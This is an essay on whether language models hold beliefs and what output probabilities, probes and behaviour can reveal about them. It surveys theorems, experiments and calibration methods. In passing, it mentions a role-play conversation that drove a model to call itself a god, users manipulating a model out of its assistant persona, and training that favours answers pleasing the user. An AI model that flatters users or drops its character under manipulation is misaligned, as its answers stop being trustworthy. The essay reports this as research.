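Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, even though only one is intelligent. His example is a machine that converses by typing. Programmers, working "with a very large grant and a lot of mechanical help" (quoted in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024), have worked out in advance a sensible reply to anything a person might type. The machine finds the conversation so far in its memory and prints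 the stored reply. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) notes that such a machine could even pass a false-belief task, which tests whether someone understands that other people can be wrong.

Block objected that the machine only retrieves what its programmers thought of. He did not think that intelligence required a human kind of mechanism, and he was willing to call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles.

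Anyone with a model's complete output distribution could in principle build such a machine by storing the probabilities of the next token after every possible text and adding a source of random numbers. The table would be finite because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need $10^{5000}$ rows for texts of 1,000 tokens alone.

The table would produce "Canberra" exactly as often as the model does. But someone could change its row for the question about the capital without changing its row for the tourist, so no single state guides both answers. On a representational account, the table has no beliefs, even if the model it copies has many. Output probabilities therefore don't determine whether a system believes anything.

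Attributing the same beliefs to the table and the model predicts their behaviour equally well, so an interpretationist must accept that if one believes that Canberra is the capital, the other does too. Most people find this hard to accept. An interpretationist could add a condition about how the system works, but would then give up the claim that behaviour alone determines what a system believes.

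The example is much less of a problem for real systems. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. A model with a trillion weights can't store $10^{5000}$ rows, so if it answers new questions sensibly, it must reuse what it has stored. Good answers to enough new questions are therefore strong evidence, though not proof, of internal states that function in some ways as beliefs do.

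### Fitting text and aiming at truth

A model might represent the world and use those representations, and still have no beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, examine an argument for this conclusion that starts from the idea that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs but not for imaginings. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, believing that you are is a mistake, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen, but imagining it isn't.

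Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states until they help to predict text. By that standard, a state is defective if it leads to bad predictions, not if it is false. On this argument, learning a model of the world doesn't change the standard. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the corpus better than a true one, a state that encoded the false picture would meet the standard. So a pretrained model's states are not beliefs, even if most of them happen to be true.

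Herrmann and Levinstein answer a cruder version of the argument, which says that a model can't know anything because it only predicts text. They reply that evolution selected humans for reproducing, but we track the truth in some areas because doing so helped. Hofweber and colleagues already grant that a model may track the truth, so this reply doesn't refute them directly. But it suggests that their argument has an implausible consequence for humans. If the ultimate goal of a selection process set the standard for every state it produced, a false belief that helped someone have more children would not be defective.

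The obvious repair is to judge a state by the particular job it does. Hearts helped our ancestors reproduce by pumping blood, and we call a heart defective when it pumps badly. A state in a pretrained model might similarly have the job of recording where Paris is, because that helps to predict text about Paris. For a popular myth, recording what people say helps to predict the text, and what they say may not be true. On this view, some of a pretrained model's states could be beliefs, but it would be difficult to tell which.

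Hofweber and colleagues think that later training can give a model's states the aim of truth. Human raters may reward truthful answers, or a camera may make the states respond to the model's surroundings. They also raise doubts about both methods, because raters reward what they believe, whether or not it is true, and a camera captures only how things look. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers avoids the first doubt, since a proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on raters' opinions, but it covers only the subjects where such checks exist.

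They also allow that pretraining alone might be enough if the developers chose the text because it was true, but not if it merely happened to be true. Oddly, this means that if two developers trained identical networks on the same text in the same order, but only one selected the text for its truth, only that developer's network would have beliefs. The networks would have the same weights, so nobody could tell them apart by their output probabilities or hidden states. One would have to know where each model came from, as with the view that a word's reference depends on its history.

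### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a model that fits it well will produce contradictions too. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) studied this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, A, and a third believed a different set, B. The rest, the O authors, believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article listed ten propositions its author believed, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles.

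When the network wrote its own articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an O author. A linear probe on its hidden state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy, which may be about as good as possible. If each token was one proposition and the two sets of propositions were equally large and didn't overlap, an O author would pick all five from the same set one time in sixteen, and even the best possible guess would be wrong about 2% of the time.

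Andreas also replaced the network's initial state with the average state from A articles. The network then wrote A articles 89% of the time, so the state that encoded the author also influenced the text.

Under the same assumptions about the two sets, a perfect predictor gives A and B propositions equal probability at the start of an article. After four A propositions, it gives a probability of 33/34, or about 97%, to the next proposition also being from A. Someone might infer from the first figure alone that the network was undecided, or from the second alone that it was convinced. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole believes none of the propositions, and that beliefs belong only to the authors it models.

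Something similar happens in a much larger model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers using the hidden states of Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. They included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day", so that the classifier wouldn't simply detect which answer the model was about to give. Then they replayed a conversation in which an AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. For questions on that topic, the classifier came to classify false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual. Its results for answers about basic science stayed roughly the same. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

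Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role that the conversation calls for. This seems more likely than the model changing its mind, since a few turns of role play are poor evidence that it is a god. If so, the classifier detects what the current character takes to be true.

### The weights, the conversation or the persona

The most obvious candidate for the believer is the model itself, the network with its trained weights. It stores the general knowledge that appears in every conversation. But if a user mentions a nut allergy, the model may avoid nuts in every recipe it suggests for the rest of the conversation, even though its weights haven't changed. The same weights can also produce different characters, such as a physician and a conspiracy theorist. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Goldstein and Lederman think no set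 of beliefs and desires adequately predicts all of this behaviour.

One could instead attribute beliefs to the model as it runs in a single conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) favours attributing "quasi-beliefs" to the thread of the conversation and its memory. On his view, the same thread can continue even if the company switches models halfway through. The beliefs can't belong to a particular piece of hardware, since one conversation may pass between several data centres and each chip handles many conversations.

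Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch would bring in a new mind. They cite an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". Its hidden states represented "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the line. A different model that took over mid-line would receive the words so far but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". This matters if beliefs and intentions are internal states, but less to an interpretationist, as long as the same beliefs still predict the replies.

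The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. He argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of the computation with the next, which is not enough for a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes forward its internal results from every earlier token, including the plan to write "rabbit".

A persona is a stable character that a model can adopt repeatedly, such as the helpful assistant that developers train it to play. If a user manipulates a model into abandoning that character halfway through a conversation, the conversation may contain contradictory assertions even though each persona remains fairly consistent. So the believer could be the persona in one conversation, or the same persona across all of a model's conversations. Beckmann and Butlin consider both options promising, as well as the option that the believer is the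 single conversation, and don't choose among the three.

Which of a model's output probabilities are evidence about a belief depends on whether the believer is the weights, a conversation, or a persona. If it is the weights, the probabilities after every possible text count. If it is a conversation, only the probabilities for continuing that conversation count, and Smolin and Wilder's measurements suggest that answers from a separate line of reasoning are usually a less reliable guide to its beliefs. If it is a persona, the relevant texts are those in which the model is playing that character. Those texts are not labelled in a table of the model's probabilities, so an investigator would first have to work out who is speaking, as Andreas's network did from the first few propositions of an article.

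## Proofs about what outputs reveal of a model's internals and beliefs

If beliefs are internal states, output probabilities can reveal them only to the extent that those probabilities determine what happens inside the network. Researchers have proved that a model's complete output distribution nearly determines its last hidden state. On another view, beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour, and output probabilities can reveal them only if no other combination of beliefs and goals explains that behaviour equally well. Researchers have also proved that an observer can determine an agent's beliefs from its behaviour only if the observer already knows a good deal about what the agent wants or how competent it is.

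### From probabilities back to the last hidden state

Let $h(x)$ be the last hidden state after the text $x$, and $u_v$ the row of the matrix $U$ that belongs to the token $v$. The logit of $v$ is $u_v \cdot h(x)$, and probabilities fix the differences between logits, so

$$\log P(v \mid x) - \log P(v_0 \mid x) = (u_v - u_{v_0}) \cdot h(x).$$

Each token $v$ gives one linear equation for the hidden state $h(x)$. If $h(x)$ has $m$ coordinates, then $m$ suitable tokens and a reference token $v_0$ give enough equations to solve for it.

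Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates and the vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "maybe", whose rows in $U$ are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. If the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 2 and 1 higher than that of "maybe", the hidden state must be $(2,1)$. But someone who didn't know $U$ couldn't work this out, because if the row for "yes" were $(2,0)$ instead, a hidden state of $(1,1)$ would give the same probabilities.

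The representations can differ only by that change of coordinates. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this result, which goes back to Roeder and others.

**Theorem (linear identifiability).** Suppose two models share a vocabulary, have last hidden states $h$ and $h'$ with $m$ coordinates each, and give every token the same probability after every text. If the first model satisfies the diversity condition, there is an invertible matrix $A$ such that $h(x) = A\,h'(x)$ for every text $x$.

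The diversity condition requires the differences between rows of $U$ to span all $m$ dimensions, and the differences between hidden states to do the same. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only around a thousand dimensions, so its $U$ has plenty of rows to span them.

The proof uses $m$ tokens $v$ whose differences $u_v - u_{v_0}$ are linearly independent. These differences are the rows of a matrix $L$, and $L'$ is the corresponding matrix for the second model. Equal probabilities imply that $L\,h(x) = L'\,h'(x)$ for every text, so $h(x) = L^{-1}L'\,h'(x)$. Since the states $h(x)$ span all $m$ dimensions, $L^{-1}L'$ must have full rank and is therefore invertible.

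The two networks can have different numbers of layers and quite different architectures. *All or None* (2024) drops the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. It proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models that share a distribution or in none.

This matters for linear probes. A probe on the last hidden state computes a score $w \cdot h(x)$ for some list of weights $w$. The rows of $L$ span the space, so there are coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_m$ for which

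$$w \cdot h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i \big[\log P(v_i \mid x) - \log P(v_0 \mid x)\big].$$

If such a probe separates true statements from false ones, someone with all the next-token probabilities can therefore compute exactly the same score. The tokens in the sum may have nothing to do with YES and NO, and finding the coefficients may take many labelled examples. So if a linear probe on the last layer beats the logit margin, the output distribution still contains the extra information, in the probabilities of other tokens.

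### Logits, samples and earlier layers

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that an outsider can recover a model's hidden state, up to a linear map, from as many log-probability differences as the state has coordinates, if the tokens are suitably chosen. The probabilities of the other tokens add no information because all of a model's logit vectors lie in a space with no more dimensions than its hidden state, as *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) explains. Jang and colleagues could get twenty probabilities for each GPT-4o token, which provide only nineteen differences.

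Samples reveal the hidden state much more slowly. Estimating a token's probability $p$ to within about 10% takes roughly $100/p$ samples. Recovering a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates requires at least 4,097 token probabilities, and the smallest of these can't be above $1/4097$, so even in the best case an outsider would need about 400,000 samples of the next token after a single text. Real distributions are far more uneven, and a token with a probability of one in a billion would take about 100 billion samples.

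The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers. Suppose we add a layer that computes whether the text has an even number of words and writes the answer into a spare coordinate, which the next layer erases. The output probabilities stay the same, but a probe on the new layer can read the answer. Nothing uses this state, so it wouldn't be a belief on either of the main accounts. But two networks could also reach the same probabilities through different steps that all affect the result. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifying earlier layers as an open problem.

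A model's outputs contain some information about more than the next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) studies logits over whole sequences, without looking at the weights, and finds that they have far fewer independent dimensions than they could. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains that in a model with this property, each text has a short vector that is enough to sample the tokens that follow, because their logits are a linear function of it. An investigator could treat that vector as a summary of what the model will write, though it need not match the activations of any particular layer.

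### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

Separately trained models never agree exactly, so it matters whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent hidden states. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' output distributions can have a small KL divergence without the models having nearly equivalent hidden states. In a small example of their construction, hidden states have two coordinates and the vocabulary is "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus".

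In one model, the rows of $U$ for these tokens point north, east, south and west, and all have length $\rho$. After a text that should continue with one of these tokens, the hidden state has length 1 and points in the same direction as that token's row, which is north for "cat". The second model is identical except that "dog" and "car" have swapped directions, both in $U$ and in the hidden states.

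After a "cat" text, both models give "cat" a logit of $\rho$. The first gives "dog" 0 and "car" $-\rho$, while the second gives "dog" $-\rho$ and "car" 0. The four kinds of text all lead to the same figures:

| Length $\rho$ | Probability of the right token | KL divergence | Distance between the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 14.1 |

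As the rows get longer, both models become almost certain of the right token, so the KL divergence between their output distributions shrinks towards zero. The hidden states don't change. No linear map turns the first model's hidden states into the second's, because a linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, and the states for "cat" and "car" are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second.

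When Nielsen and colleagues simulated their own version, lengthening the rows from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity of the hidden states, measured by mean canonical correlation, never rose above 0.001. This correlation is 1 when one set is a linear transformation of the other.

As with repeated sentences in the entailment test, the KL divergence between the two models is very small because they disagree only about tokens that almost never occur.

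The evidence that this happens in trained networks is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave their final vectors only two coordinates. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The two classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their final vectors was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their output distributions was about 1.1, nearly as large as the losses, so the experiment shows that equally good models can arrange the classes differently, but it doesn't show that models with nearly equal probabilities do. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, and in another experiment, on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

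Closeness in logits does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shift each model's logits so that they add up to zero, and define $d^2$ as the average squared distance between the two models' logit vectors. They prove that

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of one model's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the $m$ directions they use. If the logits differ by little compared with this variation, the hidden states are close to linearly equivalent.

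If every token's probability is always at least some $\tau > 0$, a small KL divergence implies a small logit distance $d$, because $d^2$ is at most $4(\log \tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. But with 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't be more than $1/50{,}000$, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 then guarantees at best that $d^2$ is below about 23,000, which is too weak to be useful.

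The 2026 experiments tested distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher classified pictures of birds, and a linear classifier could predict attributes such as crest colour from its final vectors with 92% accuracy. A student that minimised KL divergence identified the birds slightly better than its teacher (93% against 91%), but the attributes could be predicted from its final vectors with only 6% accuracy, barely better than guessing. For students that copied the logits, accuracy on the attributes was 72% or 75%.

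On this dataset, the students that copied logits also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the student trained to minimise that divergence. Part of the difference between them may therefore come from how easy each target was to optimise. Nielsen and colleagues also did not test language models, and they warn that the logits of very unlikely tokens may be partly noise. Still, two language models whose text readers cannot tell apart may differ in what a linear probe could find in them.

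### Beliefs and values trade off

We could have an exact copy of a model's hidden state and still not know what the model believes. Interpretationists would look at the model's behavior instead, but an agent's choices depend on its values as well as its beliefs.

Suppose two agents can each bet on rain, and that losing the bet would cost either of them 3 units of value. One thinks that rain has a probability of 0.6 and values the prize at 2. The other thinks that the probability is 0.75 and values the prize at 1. An observer multiplies the prize by a factor $s$ and watches when they accept:

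$$0.6 \times 2s > 0.4 \times 3 \iff s > 1, \qquad 0.75 \times s > 0.25 \times 3 \iff s > 1.$$

The two agents make the same choice however the observer scales the prize, because their bets depend only on the odds of rain multiplied by the value of the prize. This product is 3 for both agents ($1.5 \times 2$ for one and $3 \times 1$ for the other).

Bets on dry weather would distinguish the two agents. With the same prize and the same loss, the first agent accepts when $0.4 \times 2s > 0.6 \times 3$, or $s > 2.25$, and the second only when $s > 9$. This comparison assumes that the prize is worth as much to the agent on a dry day as on a wet one, which would be false for a prize such as an umbrella.

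Without some assumption of that kind, no set of choices can separate beliefs from values. Let $p(w)$ be the probability that an agent gives to the world $w$, and $V(a,w)$ the value it places on taking the action $a$ in that world. Take any other beliefs $q$ that give every world a positive probability, and define new values

$$V'(a,w) = \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}\,V(a,w).$$

If $q(w)V'(a,w) = p(w)V(a,w)$ in every world $w$, each action $a$ has the same expected value under probabilities $q$ and values $V'$ as under $p$ and $V$, so the agent makes the same choices. Similarly, a chatbot that answers a question rather than saying that it doesn't know may be confident, or it may give little weight to being wrong.

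McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reach a similar conclusion for an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible input, much as someone with a complete output distribution would. They describe a system by the world it believes it is in and the goal it tries to achieve there, and prove that every deterministic system is the uniquely best one for some such description. One description that always works is that the system believes it must do exactly what it does, and that any departure would permanently ruin its chances of achieving its goal.

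Nobody would explain a real agent that way, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which descriptions are better. They also prove that a system that acts at random, such as a language model that samples its words, is never the only optimal one under any description. If a random mixture of actions is optimal, each action in the mixture would have done equally well on its own.

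### Recovering a world model from a competent agent

An observer who knows the agent's goal can learn much more. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments. Treatment A can cure only patients for whom a hidden variable is 1, and treatment B can cure only the others. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability $\alpha$, tells the agent $\alpha$, and gradually raises $\alpha$. If the agent switches from B to A at $\alpha = 0.25$, it must regard A as three times as effective in the patients A can help as B is in the patients B can help, because $0.25 \times 3 = 0.75 \times 1$. This assumes that the agent cares only about cures. An agent that disliked the side effects of B might switch at the same point with different beliefs.

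Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about agents that can achieve long sequences of goals. They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the probabilities governing it don't change, and that the agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal consists of up to $n$ steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

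Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues give an algorithm that uses only the agent's choices and produces an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, the error is at most 0.071 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error bound is 0.0045, more than four times the probability. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned much about rare events.

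The algorithm works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, use a version that is easy to follow. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability $P = 0.73$. The agent will press it nine times, but must first choose between aiming for exactly $r$ openings and exactly $r+1$. The ratio of the two chances is

$$\frac{(9-r)\,P}{(r+1)(1-P)},$$

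which is greater than 1 precisely when $P > (r+1)/10$. A perfect agent therefore prefers seven openings to six, and also prefers seven to eight. An observer who sees those two choices can conclude that $P$ lies between 0.7 and 0.8, without ever pressing the button.

An agent that pursues goals only for the next step needs far less knowledge. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, one cannot infer a useful bound on any single transition probability from its choices.

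They also tested the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. So the method can tolerate some incompetence, at least in a small world.

The algorithm recovers how the world actually works, which differs from how the agent thinks it works if the agent has false beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that the same algorithm would recover the agent's own model, true or false, if the observer assumed that the agent acted nearly optimally according to that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model. The theorem also depends only on what the agent does, so it applies equally to Block's lookup machine, and someone who thinks that beliefs are internal states would need further evidence that the agent has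 them.

### Predicting an agent in new situations

Observers usually see an agent in only some situations, such as those it met in training. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer from this behaviour about the agent's choices in other situations. They assume that the agent acts on a causal model of the world, that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the observed situations.

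Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients had good blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of these patients, and treatment 0 worked for half of them. Each treatment worked for a third of the other patients. The AI is then used for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure, and the question is which treatment it will think is better.

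The training data show what happens to the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway, but not how the other 60% would respond if a drug improved theirs. The AI might believe that treatment 1 would now help anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything in the training data. In one, treatment 1 helps 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 helps 20%; in the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, so they can't rule out either treatment as its choice.

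Different data could rule out one of the choices. If 90% of the training patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would help at least 90% of the new patients and treatment 0 at most 55%. The AI would then choose treatment 1 whichever causal model it had. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out a choice after a known intervention of this kind. They also prove that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, no choice can be ruled out.

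Even in the training situations, an observer cannot infer some of the AI's beliefs from its behaviour. For example, one definition of fairness asks whether a person would have done equally well if they had belonged to a different group. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, the range of answers compatible with the AI's behaviour always has a width of 1 and always includes zero, which means no difference. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are nearly fair.

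Beliefs about harm are easier to limit. Suppose harm means that a patient would have recovered with treatment 0 but doesn't with treatment 1. In the training data, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients overall and treatment 1 for 60%. The share harmed by treatment 1 can't be more than the 40% for whom it fails, and could be zero. (The general formula that Bellot and colleagues print seems to use a success rate where it needs a failure rate, since it would assign the greatest possible harm to a choice between two treatments that cure everyone.)

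These limits widen if the observer is unsure of the AI's goal. When the goal is known, the AI could believe treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0 by at most 0.4. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, which is present in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure is present, the guaranteed limit rises to 0.64. If nothing connects the two, the limit rises to 1, and behaviour no longer restricts the AI's preferences.

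### When the agent fails

Lu and colleagues prove a negative result about agents that do badly. Suppose that on some set of goals with up to $n$ steps, an agent falls short of the best possible success rate by more than a fraction $\gamma$. Then for any smaller $\delta$, there is another model of the world in which the same behaviour falls short by at most $\delta$ on all those goals. For some transition, the two models' probabilities differ by more than

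$$\frac{(\gamma - \delta)\,s}{(2-\delta)\,n},$$

where $s$ is the best possible success rate for a goal in the set. So an observer who chooses a model because it makes sense of the behaviour may choose a false one.

For example, if the door opens 73% of the time, an agent that aims for nine openings out of nine may be bad at planning, or it may be planning perfectly well but believe that the door opens 95% of the time. However, the guaranteed difference can be small. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$, $s = 0.8$ and $n = 10$, it is just under 0.017.

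This doesn't contradict the result of Richens and colleagues, which assumes that the agent succeeds. But Lu and colleagues also show that, for any fixed $\delta$ below 1, a suboptimal agent that ignores the past fails to reach the required success rate on some sufficiently long goal. An observer therefore can't extract an arbitrarily accurate model of the world from such an agent by giving it longer and longer goals.

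Their alternative is to look at one transition at a time. Where the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

For a perfect agent and $n = 100$, this is 0.005, compared with 0.071 from the earlier bound at $P = 0.5$. But the procedure decides which transitions qualify by checking the agent's choices against the true probability or a good estimate of it. So it is useful for finding out where an agent understands the world, but not for finding out what the agent believes when the observer doesn't know the answer.

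### How the results fit together

| What the observer assumes about the agent | What its behaviour then fixes | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| It is optimal for some beliefs and some goal | Neither the beliefs nor the goal | McGregor and colleagues |
| It pursues known goals and succeeds at long ones | How the world works, within a margin of error | Richens and colleagues |
| It pursues a known goal and is right about what its decisions did in training | Some of its choices in new situations | Bellot and colleagues |
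| It pursues known goals but often fails | Not every transition probability | Lu and colleagues |

Assuming that the agent is competent serves much the same purpose here as Davidson's principle of charity. An observer who assumes that the agent is mostly right can use the real world to separate its beliefs from its goals. This works best for true beliefs. An observer who suspects that the agent has a false belief needs another reason to think that it is planning well or that it wants what it appears to want.

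To apply these results to a chatbot, an observer could state a goal in the prompt and treat the model's output probabilities as its policy. A complete output distribution would cover every goal anyone could write down. But the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model pursues only that goal, since later training may also have made it favor answers that are cautious or that please the user. A chatbot also receives only text, whereas the theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent observes the full state of the world.

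Levine describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which recovers a causal model from an agent with a known goal by finding the exact points at which its choices switch. The method assumes unlimited access to the agent's exact policy. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments it would take if each one returned only a sampled action.

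## Measuring beliefs from outputs alone

The probability a language model gives a sentence is the probability that it will write the sentence. An observer who has only the model's outputs cannot simply treat this as a measure of belief, because people write things for many reasons besides their being true. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, for example, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend (2026), who give this example in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that researchers should not infer the probabilities of events from the probabilities of tokens at all.

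### One coin, several probabilities

Suppose a coin lands on heads 70% of the time, and a text has just described someone tossing it. The right probability for "heads" as the next word depends on what the writer is doing.

| What the writer is doing | Probability of "heads" |
|---|---|
| Reporting every toss they saw | 0.70 |
| Reporting every tails but only a third of the heads, because heads is expected | 0.44 |
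| Guessing an unseen toss so as to be right as often as possible | 1 |

In the second row, 100 tosses produce about 23 reports of heads and 30 of tails, so heads makes up 44% of the reports. In the third row, a writer who always guesses heads is right 70% of the time, while one who guesses heads 70% of the time is right 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). All three writers may know exactly how the coin behaves.

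A chatbot is usually in the position of the third writer, because its developers reward it for good answers. If it gives "heads" a probability of 1, an observer can conclude at most that it rates heads as likelier than tails. In practice developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, which makes the result less extreme. Suppose a right guess earns a reward of 1, the penalty has strength $\beta$, and the pretrained model gave heads and tails equal probability. If heads comes up with probability $p$, the best policy satisfies

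$$\log \frac{P(\text{"heads"})}{P(\text{"tails"})} = \frac{2p-1}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives "heads" a probability of 0.88 for a coin with $p = 0.6$ and 0.98 for a coin with $p = 0.7$. These probabilities are in the right order, but nobody could recover $p$ from them without knowing $\beta$ and the pretrained model's original probabilities.

Researchers often find that chatbots assign their answers probabilities higher than the rate at which those answers are correct, and call this overconfidence. Wagner and Abend consider that description a category error. A model whose best guess at someone's birthday has a 40% chance of being right should still give that date every time someone asks, which means giving it an output probability of 100%.

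Pretrained models estimate how often people write things. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups answers that mean the same thing and reports that nearly all the pretrained models it tested are well calibrated when they answer directly. This means that when about 60% of a model's answers to a question share one meaning, that meaning is right about 60% of the time. Instruction tuning or letting the model reason before it answers can destroy this calibration. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models often start with biased probabilities for a coin but update them in a broadly Bayesian way after enough example flips in the prompt.

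Token probabilities can track the world when the text resembles a faithful record of it, but calibration is a weak test of belief. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated even if she sees clouds on some days and believes rain is more likely then.

### Many wordings for one answer

Even a writer who reports every toss can report heads as "heads", "H" or "it landed on heads". If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the writer uses the single word "heads" for 40% of those tosses but always uses "tails" for the rest, then "heads" has a probability of 0.28 and "tails" 0.30. Someone who compared the two words would wrongly conclude that the coin favours tails.

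Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so the option "puddle" may score higher than "whirlpool bath". They also report that GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the other option is "U.S. of A."

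The proposed correction divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase is improbable in both places, so the effect of its rarity largely cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0% but lowered it on another from 73.5% to 63.3%.

The ratio has a serious drawback as a measure of belief because it also cancels how probable each answer was before the question was asked. Suppose a rash raises the probability of chickenpox from 1% to 50%, and of some very rare disease from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The ratios are 50 and 100, so the method picks the rare disease even though chickenpox is far more likely.

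Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer seems more direct, but nobody has a complete list of them. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) shows that the list is sometimes unnecessary. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that went to other words for a puddle, their total with "puddle" would be 0.45, which is still below 0.55. In general, the missing wordings can't change which answer is most probable if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

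Listing the options in the prompt moves most of the probability onto them. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when instruction-tuned models were given two worked examples, other wordings could have affected at most 5% of answers. But accuracy did not always improve, and it fell substantially for some pretrained models.

Some sentences also don't belong to any one answer. Wagner and Abend ask what to do with "probably heads", which is a wording of neither "heads" nor "tails". And adding up the probabilities of different wordings doesn't correct for writers who leave out the obvious or who are trying to guess right.

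### Asking whether the answer is true

Another approach is to show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and offer the options (a) Yes and (b) No. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method in 2022, and researchers call the result P(True):

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{(a)})}{P(\text{(a)}) + P(\text{(b)})} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}},$$

where $m$ is the logit margin between (a) and (b). A margin of 2 gives 0.88. The method removes the competition between "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath", since the model only has to choose between two labels. It doesn't remove the problem with guessing. A model trained to pick the right label should pick (a) whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so P(True) could be close to 1 for answers with a 60% chance and a 95% chance of being right.

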